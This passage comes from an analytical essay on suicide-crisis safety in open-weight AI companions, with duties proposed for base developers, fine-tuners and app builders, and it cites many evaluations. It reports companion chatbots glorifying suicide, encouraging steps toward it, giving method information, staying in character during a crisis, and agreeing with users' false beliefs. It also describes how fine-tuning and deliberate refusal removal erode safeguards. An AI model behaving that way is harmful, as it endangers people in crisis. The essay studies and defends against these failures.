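The developer also has to specify how the model should respond after its first reply. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed one new risk factor in each of seven turns. They rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Nearly all the replies expressed empathy, but only 41 per cent named a specific source of help and 14 per cent invited the person to go on talking. Those invitations became less common as the disclosures accumulated. After a disclosure of past self-injury, the model was about a sixth as likely to invite more talk on the seventh turn as on the first. The model is now old and only one clinician rated each reply, but a developer could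 easily miss this failure because the replies look kind when read separately.

### Train it in

A protocol in the prompt works only while it is there, and in Martin's setup the character card replaces it. The base developer can instead train the model to follow the protocol even when it isn't in the prompt. The developer could collect a few thousand varied crisis messages, have the model answer them with the protocol in the prompt, and ask clinicians to correct the replies. It would then train the model on the corrected replies with the protocol removed from the prompt. The results in *Risk and Refusal* suggest that even small models can already write a much better reply and mainly need training to make it the default.

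Some training examples should place the crisis deep inside a role-play, so that the model learns to step out of character. Others should only resemble a crisis, such as a murder mystery, a sad song or a complaint that an exam is killing someone. Without these, the model may show a hotline to everyone who writes something dark, which would give fine-tuners a good reason to train the behaviour out.

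A developer could also use reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the model's replies and training favours the ones that score well. This needs fewer hand-written replies, but the model may learn to recite whatever the judge rewards. If it gives a frightened teenager and a drunk widower the same reply, this has probably happened.

### Test it over long conversations

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRROR-Eval, the most relevant test of companions so far. The team, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each on eight product configurations: Replika, three characters on Character.AI, and the general chatbots Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A language model played six users, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old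 widow. The user had suicidal thoughts in every conversation, and a suicide plan in half of them.

A second language model, GPT-5.4, rated every turn. It scored the user's risk on a five-level scale and classified the chatbot's recognition of that risk as full, partial or absent. It also checked for nine harmful behaviours, such as shaming the user or discouraging contact with other people, and seven protective ones, such as giving a crisis resource. A conversation failed if it contained one harmful behaviour, even if the rest of it was kind.

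The companion apps did far worse than most of the general chatbots. Between 77 and 93 per cent of their conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours, compared with 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 17 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 36 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.3, at 83 per cent, did about as badly as the companions. Even the two best chatbots did something harmful in nearly half their conversations.

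The gap widened when the user had a plan. The share of conversations containing five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23 to 10 per cent for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65 to 100 per cent for Grok. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful behaviours per conversation to 18. In 71 per cent of companion app conversations where the user had a plan, the app at least once glorified suicide, encouraged a step towards it or gave information about methods. Only 18 per cent of these conversations included any crisis referral, compared with 97 per cent for the general chatbots. One of the simulated users was a man of 42, close to Martin's age. When he had a plan, companion apps averaged 17.4 harmful behaviours and general chatbots 3.9.

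Liao and colleagues call the companions' harm "crisis-agnostic". That seems wrong, because their own figures rise from about 11 harmful behaviours per conversation at ideation to about 19 at planning. They are right that recognising a crisis doesn't guarantee a safe reply, since Grok fully recognised the risk in 85 per cent of its conversations and still did badly.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model playing a suicidal man may disclose things more neatly than a real man, who might change the subject or close the window. The only judge was GPT-5.4, made by the same company as GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but that doesn't show that the judge applied them correctly. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps at the planning stage, although the researchers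 later revised the rubric. The judge may also flag more behaviour when the user's words are more explicit. These problems seem unlikely to explain a gap between 10 and 90 per cent, though they could easily change how the companions rank against each other.

The bigger limitation for a base model developer is that all eight configurations were hosted products. Each combined a model with hidden instructions and filters, so the test can't show how much of the harm came from the model. A developer can find out by running the published code on its own model, first with no character and then with several companion characters. A test of the same size needs 19,200 replies and would cost only about $580 if the three models involved process 15,000 tokens per reply at $2 per million tokens (both figures are invented).

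Clinicians' time costs more, but not much more. If each of Judd's raters attended one 90-minute session, all 829 ratings took about 65 hours. A developer can also start from *VERA-MH* (2026), an open-source suicide-safety test with simulated users and a rubric that clinicians and suicide-prevention experts helped design. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) published the test's code, simulated conversations and clinicians' ratings, so a developer can check an AI judge against human ratings before relying on it.

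Twenty turns might fill one long evening, but Martin has talked to his character for five months. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models with a persistent simulated user, on topics other than suicide. Safe replies fell from at least 85 per cent at the start to between 15 and 44 per cent after about 50 replies. Martin isn't trying to get unsafe replies, but developers should still run some tests of about 50 replies, with saved memories from earlier conversations.

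### What tests of open-weight models have found

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested two open-weight models, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3.2, and three closed ones, all now dated. Each model answered about 2,000 single messages, of which 380 expressed suicidal thoughts, and an AI judge rated the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5. On the suicidal messages, the judge gave the lowest rating to 1.0 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers and 2.2 per cent of Llama-4-Scout's. The closed models ranged from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 6.4 per cent for Grok-4-fast, so being open-weight did not by itself make a model worse. The judge's ratings were within one point of a human's 84 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent between two human raters.

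A failure rate of 2 per cent sounds low, but it applies to one message. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 2.2 per cent chance of giving a bad reply each time, the chance of at least one bad reply in 20 is 36 per cent. This assumes that replies are independent, which they aren't in a real conversation, because a model may keep answering well after a good reply or get worse after a bad one. The calculation is still a good reason not to approve a companion's base model based only on tests of single messages.

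Both of those open-weight models are also much too large for Martin's graphics card. The two 2026 studies by Goel's group tested models that would fit, but only one reply at a time and without a companion character. The published tests cover companions on company servers and small models without a character, but there may be none of a complete offline companion, with a compressed fine-tune, a character card and months of saved conversation. The developer of a base model could run such a test before release with software that is free to download.

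### Test it again after ordinary changes

Most people who run a companion at home don't use the model exactly as the developer released it. The developer should therefore repeat its crisis tests on a 4-bit copy, on a copy with a romantic character in the prompt, and on a copy it has fine-tuned on a small amount of role-play. A fine-tune of that size costs almost nothing compared with the original training.

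Before releasing a base model, a developer could train copies of it to be more affectionate and test how they respond to a user in crisis. OpenAI did a similar test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking to see what a malicious user could achieve. Hobbyists who want a more affectionate chatbot are much more common on model hubs than bioterrorists, so developers have reason to test for that use too.

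The developer should expect the model to lose some of its safety behaviour when others modify it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the new data is harmless. *Risk and Refusal* gives some idea of what happens when someone removes refusals on purpose, as the makers of "uncensored" models do. When Goel and colleagues suppressed refusal inside Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, explicit refusals of suicidal posts almost disappeared, but the replies named the risk of suicide less often in all six comparisons and had more faults in five. With the Reddit posts, the share of Llama's replies with a fault rose from 48 to 72 per cent.

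Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it good at supporting a user in crisis, and a hobbyist who only wanted franker fiction may damage its crisis replies without noticing. This gives the developer a reason to base crisis behaviour on a supportive reply instead of a refusal. Few people would deliberately remove a supportive reply, although the experiment suggests they might still weaken it by accident.

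If the crisis reply disappears after a light fine-tune, the developer can train on more varied examples and test again. It can also publish the crisis examples for fine-tuners to mix into their own data, and a short test they can run on a home computer. Publishing these takes almost no effort, and for a model like Martin's it might do more good than another month of training at the company.

### Document what happened

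Developers usually publish a licence, a model card describing the model and its test results, and sometimes a list of forbidden uses. Meta's 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4 prohibits using the model to promote or facilitate self-harm, including suicide, and prohibits failing to tell users about a system's known dangers. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't list forbidden uses, but the model's card includes test scores for self-harm. Neither company's documents explain how the model should behave as a companion.

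These rules would have done little for Martin. The person who fine-tuned his model didn't set out to promote suicide, and didn't know of any danger because they never looked for one. Meta or any other developer would also struggle to enforce a licence against someone known only by a username. If a developer banned companions altogether, a court might see the ban as a disclaimer nobody expected to work, because role-play is such a common use of open models.

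The developer could make the model card more useful by reporting crisis results separately for each model size, for long role-plays, for the 4-bit copy and for the sample fine-tune. It could also list the languages it tested and describe remaining failures without reproducing dangerous replies. It could warn fine-tuners that their changes may remove the crisis behaviour and explain how to check. The developer has a selfish reason to do this. Results from before and after fine-tuning are the best evidence that a defect wasn't in the part it supplied, but bad results would help the family's case.

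The documentation needs to be clear enough for a volunteer to learn from it, in a few minutes, what the model does when someone says they intend to die.

### Ship a separate classifier

A classifier that runs beside the companion can catch a crisis that the companion's reply fails to address, and fine-tuning the companion doesn't change the classifier. Several developers already offer free classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, so even at 4 bits per parameter it takes about 6 gigabytes, all the memory on a modest graphics card. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and needs about 0.3 gigabytes at 4 bits, which leaves room for a companion.

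Both have a category for suicide and self-harm, but it mainly covers content that encourages or assists them, so these classifiers are better suited to catching a harmful reply than to detecting that a user is in trouble. Martin's message doesn't request or encourage anything, so a classifier might let it pass. Or it might label the message unsafe, and a program that blocks unsafe messages would then cut him off. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is more flexible because it applies whatever written policy the app builder supplies, but even its smaller version has about 20 billion parameters, too many to run beside a companion on most home computers.

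A base developer could fill this gap with a small classifier that separates passing sadness from suicidal thoughts, and suicidal thoughts from a plan or intention. This may be difficult for a small model. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested how well more than 40 models assessed suicide risk in Chinese group chats. Proprietary models generally had F1 scores above 70 per cent, a measure that combines the share of real cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Smaller open models did much worse. Most models also did worse when they were given a single message without the surrounding conversation, so the classifier should read the last several turns.

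A false alarm from an offline classifier does less harm than one from a hosted classifier. The program shows a short message that the user can close, and nobody sends the police to the user's home or alerts a relative. The developer can therefore set the classifier to react to weaker signs than a hosted service would, though users will switch it off if it interrupts every sad scene.

### Decide whether to release

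Before testing, the developer needs to decide which results would stop the release, because it will be harder to choose a strict limit once it has set a launch date. One reasonable limit is that the model must not encourage suicide or give information about methods in any test conversation, though a small number of lesser faults, such as a clumsy referral, would be acceptable.

If a developer runs n independent test conversations without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After a thousand clean conversations, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent. At that rate, if 10,000 people in crisis talked to the model in a year (an invented figure), about 30 of them would get a reply that the developer would have considered disqualifying.

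A developer with bad test results can retrain the model, withhold only the sizes that fail, or first offer the model for a few months on its own servers, where it can still correct mistakes. Refusing to release the model at all seems excessive for a fault that a few thousand training examples might fix, and if the developer had refused, Martin could have downloaded a competitor's model. But a company that found its model encouraging suicide and published it unchanged could hardly defend itself by pointing to worse models.

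Once the weights are public, a determined user can retrain the model until little of the crisis behaviour is left, and no known method reliably prevents that. Some safeguards are harder to remove than others. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a model resisted extensive retraining after they filtered text about biological threats out of its original training data. A developer could likewise filter out detailed information about suicide methods, but not the whole subject, because a model trained on no text about suicide would probably miss signs that a user was suicidal.

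Most people in crisis aren't determined to remove a safeguard, so the objection is weaker than it seems. Suppose that 1,000 people in crisis use companions built from one model, that better training cuts the share who get a bad reply from 50 to 5 per cent, and that the training survives in 60 per cent of the copies they use. The 50 and 5 per cent figures are roughly in line with the results of clinicians' instructions in single-reply tests, and the 60 per cent figure is invented. In this example, the training spares 270 people a bad reply. Under Learned Hand's test, that benefit counts in favour of doing the work, whatever happens to the 400 people whose copies lose the training.

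The objection about determined users doesn't apply to Martin either, because he never removed a safeguard. He picked a file that suited his graphics card, and somebody else had already weakened the safeguard, probably without meaning to. Reasonable care can't require a base developer to build a safeguard that nobody can remove, but it can require one that survives a hobbyist fine-tuning the model on some romantic dialogue. The company that trained Martin's original model taught it to urge suicidal users to seek help. Whether the company was careless depends largely on whether it checked how easily fine-tuning would undo this training, and on what it told fine-tuners if it knew.

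### A checklist for the base developer

The costs are rough judgements, relative to the cost of training a model.

| Task | What a careful developer would do | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Write a crisis protocol with clinicians that covers later turns, role-play and users in any country | Very low | The document covers only refusals and a hotline number |
| Train | Teach the protocol through varied examples, including fiction that only resembles a crisis | Low, mostly clinicians' time | Good replies only when the protocol is in the prompt, or hotlines in ordinary stories |
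| Test | Run hundreds of long conversations for each model size, and have clinicians check a sample of the AI judge's ratings | Low | The model recognises the plan but stays in character, or stops inviting the user to talk |
| Retest after changes | Repeat the tests on a 4-bit copy, a companion character and a small role-play fine-tune | Low | The crisis reply disappears after a light fine-tune |
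| Document | Publish the results, the remaining failures, the crisis examples and a short test for fine-tuners | Very low, apart from the legal risk of bad results | A volunteer can't find out how the model handles a crisis |
| Add a classifier | Release a small one that detects people in crisis as well as harmful replies | Moderate | It misses indirect statements, or users switch it off |
| Decide on release | Set limits before testing, and retrain or delay if the model exceeds them | Low if it passes, high if a launch slips | The company changes the limit after seeing the results |

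## What the fine-tuner and the app builder can do

The hobbyist who fine-tuned Martin's model and the volunteers who built the program and character he used made the last design choices before he typed anything. They also knew that people would use the result as a companion. They are best placed to notice and fix a dangerous reply, so they may carry the largest share of the duty, although they have the least money.

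Neither the fine-tuner nor the volunteers who build the app can test every combination of model and character, because the fine-tuner doesn't know which characters people will load and the volunteers don't know which models they will use. It would be sensible for the fine-tuner to test the model with a few typical characters, and for the volunteers to test the characters they supply with the models they recommend. The volunteers can also build safeguards into the app that work with any model.

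### How further training changes a model's safety

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmless training data weakens a model's refusals. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, using general instructions, coding tasks, school maths problems and medical exam questions. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and with 34 to 59 per cent after a short run on the instructions or coding tasks. The maths and medical questions mostly did not weaken refusals in this way.

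A fine-tuner therefore can't tell whether a model is still safe by looking at the data. One good result is also weak evidence that the next upload will be safe. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed, compliance differed by up to 26 points. Stopping early helps only partly, because in the runs that weakened refusals, about two-fifths of the damage had typically occurred after an eighth of the training.

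The researchers also fitted a probe, a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. The same probe still worked almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 92 per cent of the harmful requests. The models apparently still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that. If the same is true of suicidal messages, which the study didn't test, a little extra training might restore a good crisis reply, because the model could already recognise a crisis.

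Role-play training has similar effects. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on 95 characters, and its average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98.5 to 74.8 per cent. Training on villains reduced refusals more than training on kinder characters did.

One way to preserve a model's refusals during role-play training begins by finding the risky training examples. The method compares how likely the model is to produce each example when told to play the character and when told to play the character and be unsafe. An example counts as risky if the unsafe instructions make it more likely. Training then penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour on those examples. In a test with ten characters, ordinary training cut Llama's average refusal rate from 95 to 73 per cent, while the safer method kept it at 87 per cent with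 almost the same role-play score. A fine-tuner can apparently keep most of a model's refusals with little loss in role-play quality.

A companion can fail Martin by agreeing with him as well as by refusing. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer, then trained five models on them. The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models were 11 points more likely than the originals to answer wrongly.

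Two of the models trained on the same conversations in a cold style showed little or no such decline, so the warmth itself seems to be responsible. Instructions to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect, so a character card can cause some of the same trouble. The study tested factual questions rather than hopeless beliefs such as "nobody would miss me", but a companion that has learned to please sad people seems more likely to accept those beliefs too.

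The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A fine-tuner who checked only for refusals would have found nothing wrong.

At least one popular companion model has done very badly in simulated crises. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built conversations from 18 reported cases of harm and had an AI judge rate every reply. The models they tested included Euryale, a community fine-tune widely used for companions and role-play. In the suicide scenarios, the judge rated 58.7 per cent of Euryale's replies as making matters worse and 91.9 per cent of GPT-5's as improving them. We can't tell from this whether the fine-tuning was to blame, because the researchers didn't test the model Euryale was made from. The judge also read a description of the expected bad outcome before rating each reply,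 which may have made its ratings harsher.

None of these experiments compares a model's crisis replies before and after companion training. The fine-tuner has both versions of the model on disk and can make that comparison.

### Compare crisis replies before and after training

The fine-tuner could write 100 short conversations in which a user becomes suicidal, and run the same user messages through the original model and the fine-tuned one. Fixed messages are less realistic than a simulated user who reacts, but they make the two sets of replies easier to compare. Each conversation should last at least seven turns. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions under deliberate pressure, and the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8 per cent at one turn to 28.1 per cent at seven. The first reply was usually safe even in the seven-turn conversations that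 became unsafe.

The fine-tuner could score replies with the five yes-or-no questions that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed with mental health experts for *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*. The questions are whether the reply shows empathy, offers a practical way to cope, invites the person to say more, asks about the risk, and points to outside help. A reply that encourages suicide or gives information about methods should fail the whole conversation, whatever else it does well. An AI judge can score the conversations first. According to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), the judge in the free VERA-MH test reached an agreement score of 0.81 with clinicians' consensus. The fine-tuner should still read every conversation the judge fails and a sample of those it passes.

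One hundred conversations are enough to reveal a large change. Suppose the original fails 5 and the fine-tuned model fails 20. With failure rates p₁ and p₂ in n conversations each, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

which comes to 9 percentage points. The true increase is then probably between 6 and 24 points. With only 20 conversations and the same rates, the margin would be 20 points, and the fine-tuner couldn't tell whether the training had done any harm. A gaming computer could produce all the replies overnight.

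The test should use the exact files that people will download, including the 4-bit version. If the model does badly, the fine-tuner can mix crisis examples into the training data, adopt the safer role-play method, and test again. None of this compromises anyone's privacy, because the users in the conversations are invented.

Fine-tuners who deliberately remove refusals have even more reason to run the comparison, because they know they have changed something the base developer added for safety.

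### Disclose the result where people will see it

A two-sentence warning at the top of the download page would be enough, for example: "In 100 test conversations about suicide, this version gave a dangerous or unhelpful reply in 20, and the original model did so in 5. Don't rely on it in a crisis." A fine-tuner who ran no tests should say so instead of giving figures.

A result posted on a model's web page can get lost when other hobbyists compress the model and upload it elsewhere. But GGUF files can hold notes about the model, so the fine-tuner can put the result in the file itself, and the volunteers' program could display it whenever someone loads the model. A person in Martin's state might ignore it, but the volunteers, who decide which models to recommend, probably wouldn't.

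A bad test result could count against the fine-tuner in court, as it could against a base developer, but a fine-tuner who finds a problem can fix the model before anyone downloads it.

### Keep a way out of character

A companion should not stay in character while a user plans suicide, so the program needs a visible button that stops the story. It should also offer this exit when it detects a crisis. Pressing the button would replace the character's instructions with a short crisis protocol like the one that Goel and colleagues tested on small models. The change of voice should be gentle. Martin has talked to this character for five months, and if it vanishes when he admits to being suicidal, he may feel punished for telling it. The program could say that it is pausing the story, that the character will still be there afterwards, and that it is going to ask him something directly.

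Changing the instructions won't repair a model whose training has damaged its crisis replies. Many hobbyists fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. They often merge the adapter into the model before uploading it. If the fine-tuner also published the adapter separately, the app could load it on top of the original model and switch it off in a crisis, so that the original model answered. This wouldn't reduce the user's privacy and would use almost no extra memory, and it would help as long as the original model answers well.

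*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely open-weight models keep to their default role as an assistant. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to that role when discussing coding but drifted from it in therapy-like exchanges, even though nobody had asked them to play another character. Messages in which the user disclosed something painful were among those that caused the drift.

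The researchers then stopped this activity from falling below its usual level. On prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, harmful replies fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss in performance on other tests. A companion with this limit always on might play its character poorly, but a program could apply the limit only during a crisis. The researchers tested it on two models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, so somebody would first have to show that it works on a model small enough for Martin's computer.

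The volunteers can't avoid the problem by writing only kind characters. In MIRROR-Eval, Liao and colleagues tested one Character.AI model as a best friend, a therapist and a bully, and each persona averaged at least 12 harmful behaviours per conversation.

### Detect risk on the device

The program can offer the exit at the right moment only if it notices the crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the volunteers' program had 10,000 weekly users and the same rate applied, 15 of them would be in crisis each week. Suppose a detector has 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it catches 90 per cent of the people in crisis, and 99 per cent specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 99 per cent of everyone else. It finds 13 or 14 of the 15, but it also flags 1 per cent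 of the other 9,985 users, which is about 100 people. In general,

share of alerts that are right = s × p / [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of users in crisis, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Here the answer is 12 per cent, or about one alert in eight.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. People who choose a companion may be lonelier than ChatGPT's users, so crises may be more common among them. Other detectors may also be less accurate than this one. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), a model working from English translations found 16 of 18 high-risk calls but wrongly flagged 6 of the other 42.

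| Assumptions, for 10,000 weekly users | In crisis | Found | Wrongly flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% in crisis, 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 15 | 13 or 14 | About 100 | 1 in 8 |
| The same detector, but 1% in crisis | 100 | 90 | 99 | Nearly 1 in 2 |
| 0.15% in crisis, accuracy of the helpline model | 15 | 13 | About 1,430 | 1 in 108 |
| The first detector, plus a second check that clears 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | 15 | 12 | 10 | Just over 1 in 2 |

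The helpline figures are probably too pessimistic for a companion. Nearly everyone who rings a helpline is distressed, so the calls are hard to tell apart, and the sample was tiny. But even 99 per cent specificity is demanding, because it applies to a whole week. If a user sends 200 messages a week and the program checks each one separately, it can raise only about one false alarm per 20,000 messages to meet that standard.

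If each alert sent the police to someone's home, the detector in the first row would cause about 5,200 mistaken visits a year among 10,000 users, each carrying the risks that make crisis lines treat rescue as a last resort. The 700 or so correct alerts would also send police to many people who would have accepted gentler help. No plausible improvement in the detector would make it reasonable to call the police automatically.

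When a user's messages suggest he may be suicidal, the program could ask, "Some of what you wrote makes me wonder whether you're thinking about suicide. Are you?" A user who is writing a murder mystery can click "no" and carry on. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no evidence that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal. Asking is also the best second check available, because the user knows the answer. If he says yes, the program no longer has to rely on a guess. If he says no, it should leave the help button on the screen and ask again if the signs get stronger.

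*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check already used in Ash, a hosted app made for mental health support. A fast classifier flags anything that might be a concern, and a slower language model then confirms or rejects the flag. The volunteers could do the same offline, using a small classifier for the first stage and the companion's own model, temporarily given different instructions, for the second.

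The researchers, most of whom work for Ash's maker, also checked how much the app's classifier missed. Another AI flagged 576 of 10,000 real conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The classifier had caught 300 of these. Clinicians read the other 276 and found such risk in 45. Even if all 300 catches were right, the classifier had caught at most 87 per cent of the real cases in that group. Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources in 42 of the 45, which is a good reason to have both a detector and a model that answers well.

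Small models may miss more signs of crisis than large ones. *Menta* (2025) describes a mental health model that runs on a phone and reports that it was better at detecting depression and stress than suicide risk. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 real Replika conversations and found that they had limited ability to notice harm that nobody stated openly. The help button should therefore always be visible, so that users can still get help when the model misses a signal.

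A second detector could check the companion's replies. Liao and colleagues trained one for CompanionSafe, and it recognised types of harmful reply far better than existing safety classifiers. It has 8 billion parameters, which makes it too big to run beside the companion on a graphics card like Martin's, but newer computers may be able to run both.

Some users will object to any detector, because they moved to a local model to stop software from watching them. The volunteers can answer most of this objection by explaining that the detector sends nothing off the computer, that anyone can read its code, and that it needn't keep a record after the conversation ends. A partner or parent with access to the computer could still find a log of alerts, which is a good reason not to keep one. The detector should be on by default, with a switch to turn it off. Users can remove it from free software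 anyway, and they may be more willing to keep a feature they control.

### Show help near the user

The volunteers can include a list of crisis lines with the program and ask the user once which country he is in. That reveals far less than tracking his location, and the answer stays on his disk. Phone numbers change, so the list should show the date when somebody last checked it, and each update to the program should refresh the list.

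The program could display a QR code for Martin to scan with the phone on his desk. The code would open the dialler with a crisis line's number already entered, or start a text to the line. This works with the computer offline and spares a distressed person from copying digits.

### Store a safety plan made in calm times

A safety plan is one of the better-supported things a companion can offer. The program can supply the headings and let the user fill them in, perhaps after a week or two of ordinary use. It shouldn't wait for a crisis, when he may not be able to think of anyone to list. It should leave the section on making his surroundings safer blank, without examples. If he lists only the companion under people he can turn to, the program should ask whether there is also a person he could turn to.

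Commercial products have set a low standard for crisis support. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* reports that AI mental health apps averaged 24.9 out of 65 points for their crisis features. Earlier reviews it cites found that most apps for depression and suicide prevention lacked a working safety plan.

The plan may be the most private file on the computer. Encrypting it with a separate password would protect it from other people in the house, but someone in crisis might forget the password. Encryption that unlocks with the computer's normal login is a reasonable compromise. The program should also offer to print the plan so the user can read it when the computer is off.

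### Offer a message to a chosen contact

Contacting another person is the hardest feature to reconcile with privacy, so the app should do it only for users who have set it up. The user chooses a contact, asks for that person's agreement, and writes the message in advance, while he is well. The message doesn't need to quote the conversation. Martin could write to his sister, "I'm having a bad night and I'd like you to ring me."

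The safest version sends the message only when the user presses "send". Some people might want the program to send it for them, because they know they won't press anything in a crisis. The program could let them choose this in advance. If they then said they were suicidal and stopped responding, it would send the message after a visible countdown that they could cancel. An alert from the detector alone should never send it. If 2,000 of the 10,000 users had named a contact, sending on alerts alone would produce about 20 mistaken messages a week, and relatives would learn to ignore them.

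The volunteers have no servers, and a commercial texting service would learn who the user's contact is, so it is better to send the message through the user's own email account or phone. For someone like Martin, who disconnects his computer, the program can show another barcode that opens the finished text on his phone, addressed to his sister. He has to press "send" himself, but nothing passes through the computer's network connection.

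This is also the feature most likely to increase the volunteers' legal risk. Courts often require people who take on protecting someone else to use reasonable care, especially if that person relied on them. If Martin believed that the program would alert his sister and a bug prevented the alert, his family would have a better claim than if the feature had never existed. The volunteers should test it often, tell the user when a message has failed, and never suggest that help is coming before someone has replied. They should also explain that the feature can't replace an emergency call.

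### Should the law require any of this?

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI consider how Britain and the European Union could regulate people who modify models. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, make the original developers guard against modifications, or clarify existing law and publish voluntary guidance. The researchers recommend guidance now, duties on original developers where governments regulate them, and duties on modifiers only if harm continues.

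If governments eventually regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest covering only those who alter a model that is itself regulated. These modifiers must also have significantly changed its safeguards knowingly or on purpose, or have some other reason to believe they could have created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with an authority and show either that they had not raised the risk too far or that they had dealt with it. Williams and colleagues also mention testing the modified model and reporting incidents as possible duties.

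The fine-tuner in Martin's case trained a model to refuse less, which sounds like knowingly altering its safeguards. But the proposal is mainly aimed at powerful models that could help someone build a weapon, and a regulator might never cover a model small enough to run on a home computer. The EU's rule on modifiers already excludes the fine-tuner.

Zhang (2026) goes further in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, arguing that fine-tuning changes what a model does, though the law treats it as an ordinary use. Zhang would therefore base liability on control and have the fine-tuner owe a duty of care throughout the process. Zhang would also use an objective standard to judge what a fine-tuner should have foreseen, create separate liability for training data, and require fine-tuners to disclose risks and keep records.

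The objective standard would matter most to Martin's family. The fine-tuner couldn't avoid liability merely by saying that he had never thought about suicidal users, because a reasonable person training a romantic companion would think about them. The records would also help by showing what he changed and whether he tested it.

The obvious objection to placing duties on hobbyists is that they are numerous, anonymous and poor. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small developers might give up because of the cost of complying, or ignore the rules because they were unlikely to be caught. A regulator would struggle to find someone known only by a username, who may live in another country. Hobbyists may also not understand the original model well enough to know what their changes have broken.

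This objection is convincing against registration and formal safety reports, but much weaker against a test that runs overnight and two sentences on a download page. A sensible law would require the full set of safeguards from businesses that sell companions, because a regulator can identify and fine them. For unpaid hobbyists, governments could publish a free test and a short guide. Williams and colleagues point out that official guidance may influence what courts regard as reasonable care, so even a voluntary guide would have some effect.

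### A checklist for fine-tuners and app builders

| Task | Who does it | Cost to privacy | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same crisis conversations before and after training | Fine-tuner | None | Only refusals, or only first replies, get tested |
| Disclose the result on the page and in the file | Fine-tuner | None | The warning disappears when someone uploads the model again |
| Keep a way out of character | App builder, with a separate adapter from the fine-tuner | None | The character treats the exit as part of the story |
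| Detect risk and ask a question | App builder | Low, if the program keeps no log | Interruptions in every sad scene, or no help unless the detector fires |
| Show crisis lines for the user's country | App builder | Very low | An old or foreign number |
| Store a safety plan | App builder | Moderate if other people use the computer | The first invitation comes during a crisis |
| Offer a message to a chosen contact | App builder | High, so only for users who choose it | A false alarm sends it, or it fails without telling the user |

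## What model hubs, app stores and other distributors can do

The fine-tuner's warning and the volunteers' safeguards help only the people who find them, and distributors have a lot of influence over who does. The hub where Martin found his model decided what appeared beside the download button. A distributor usually knows less about a model than the person who trained it, but regulators can find the distributor, and it can reach thousands of users at once.

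### What each distributor knows and controls

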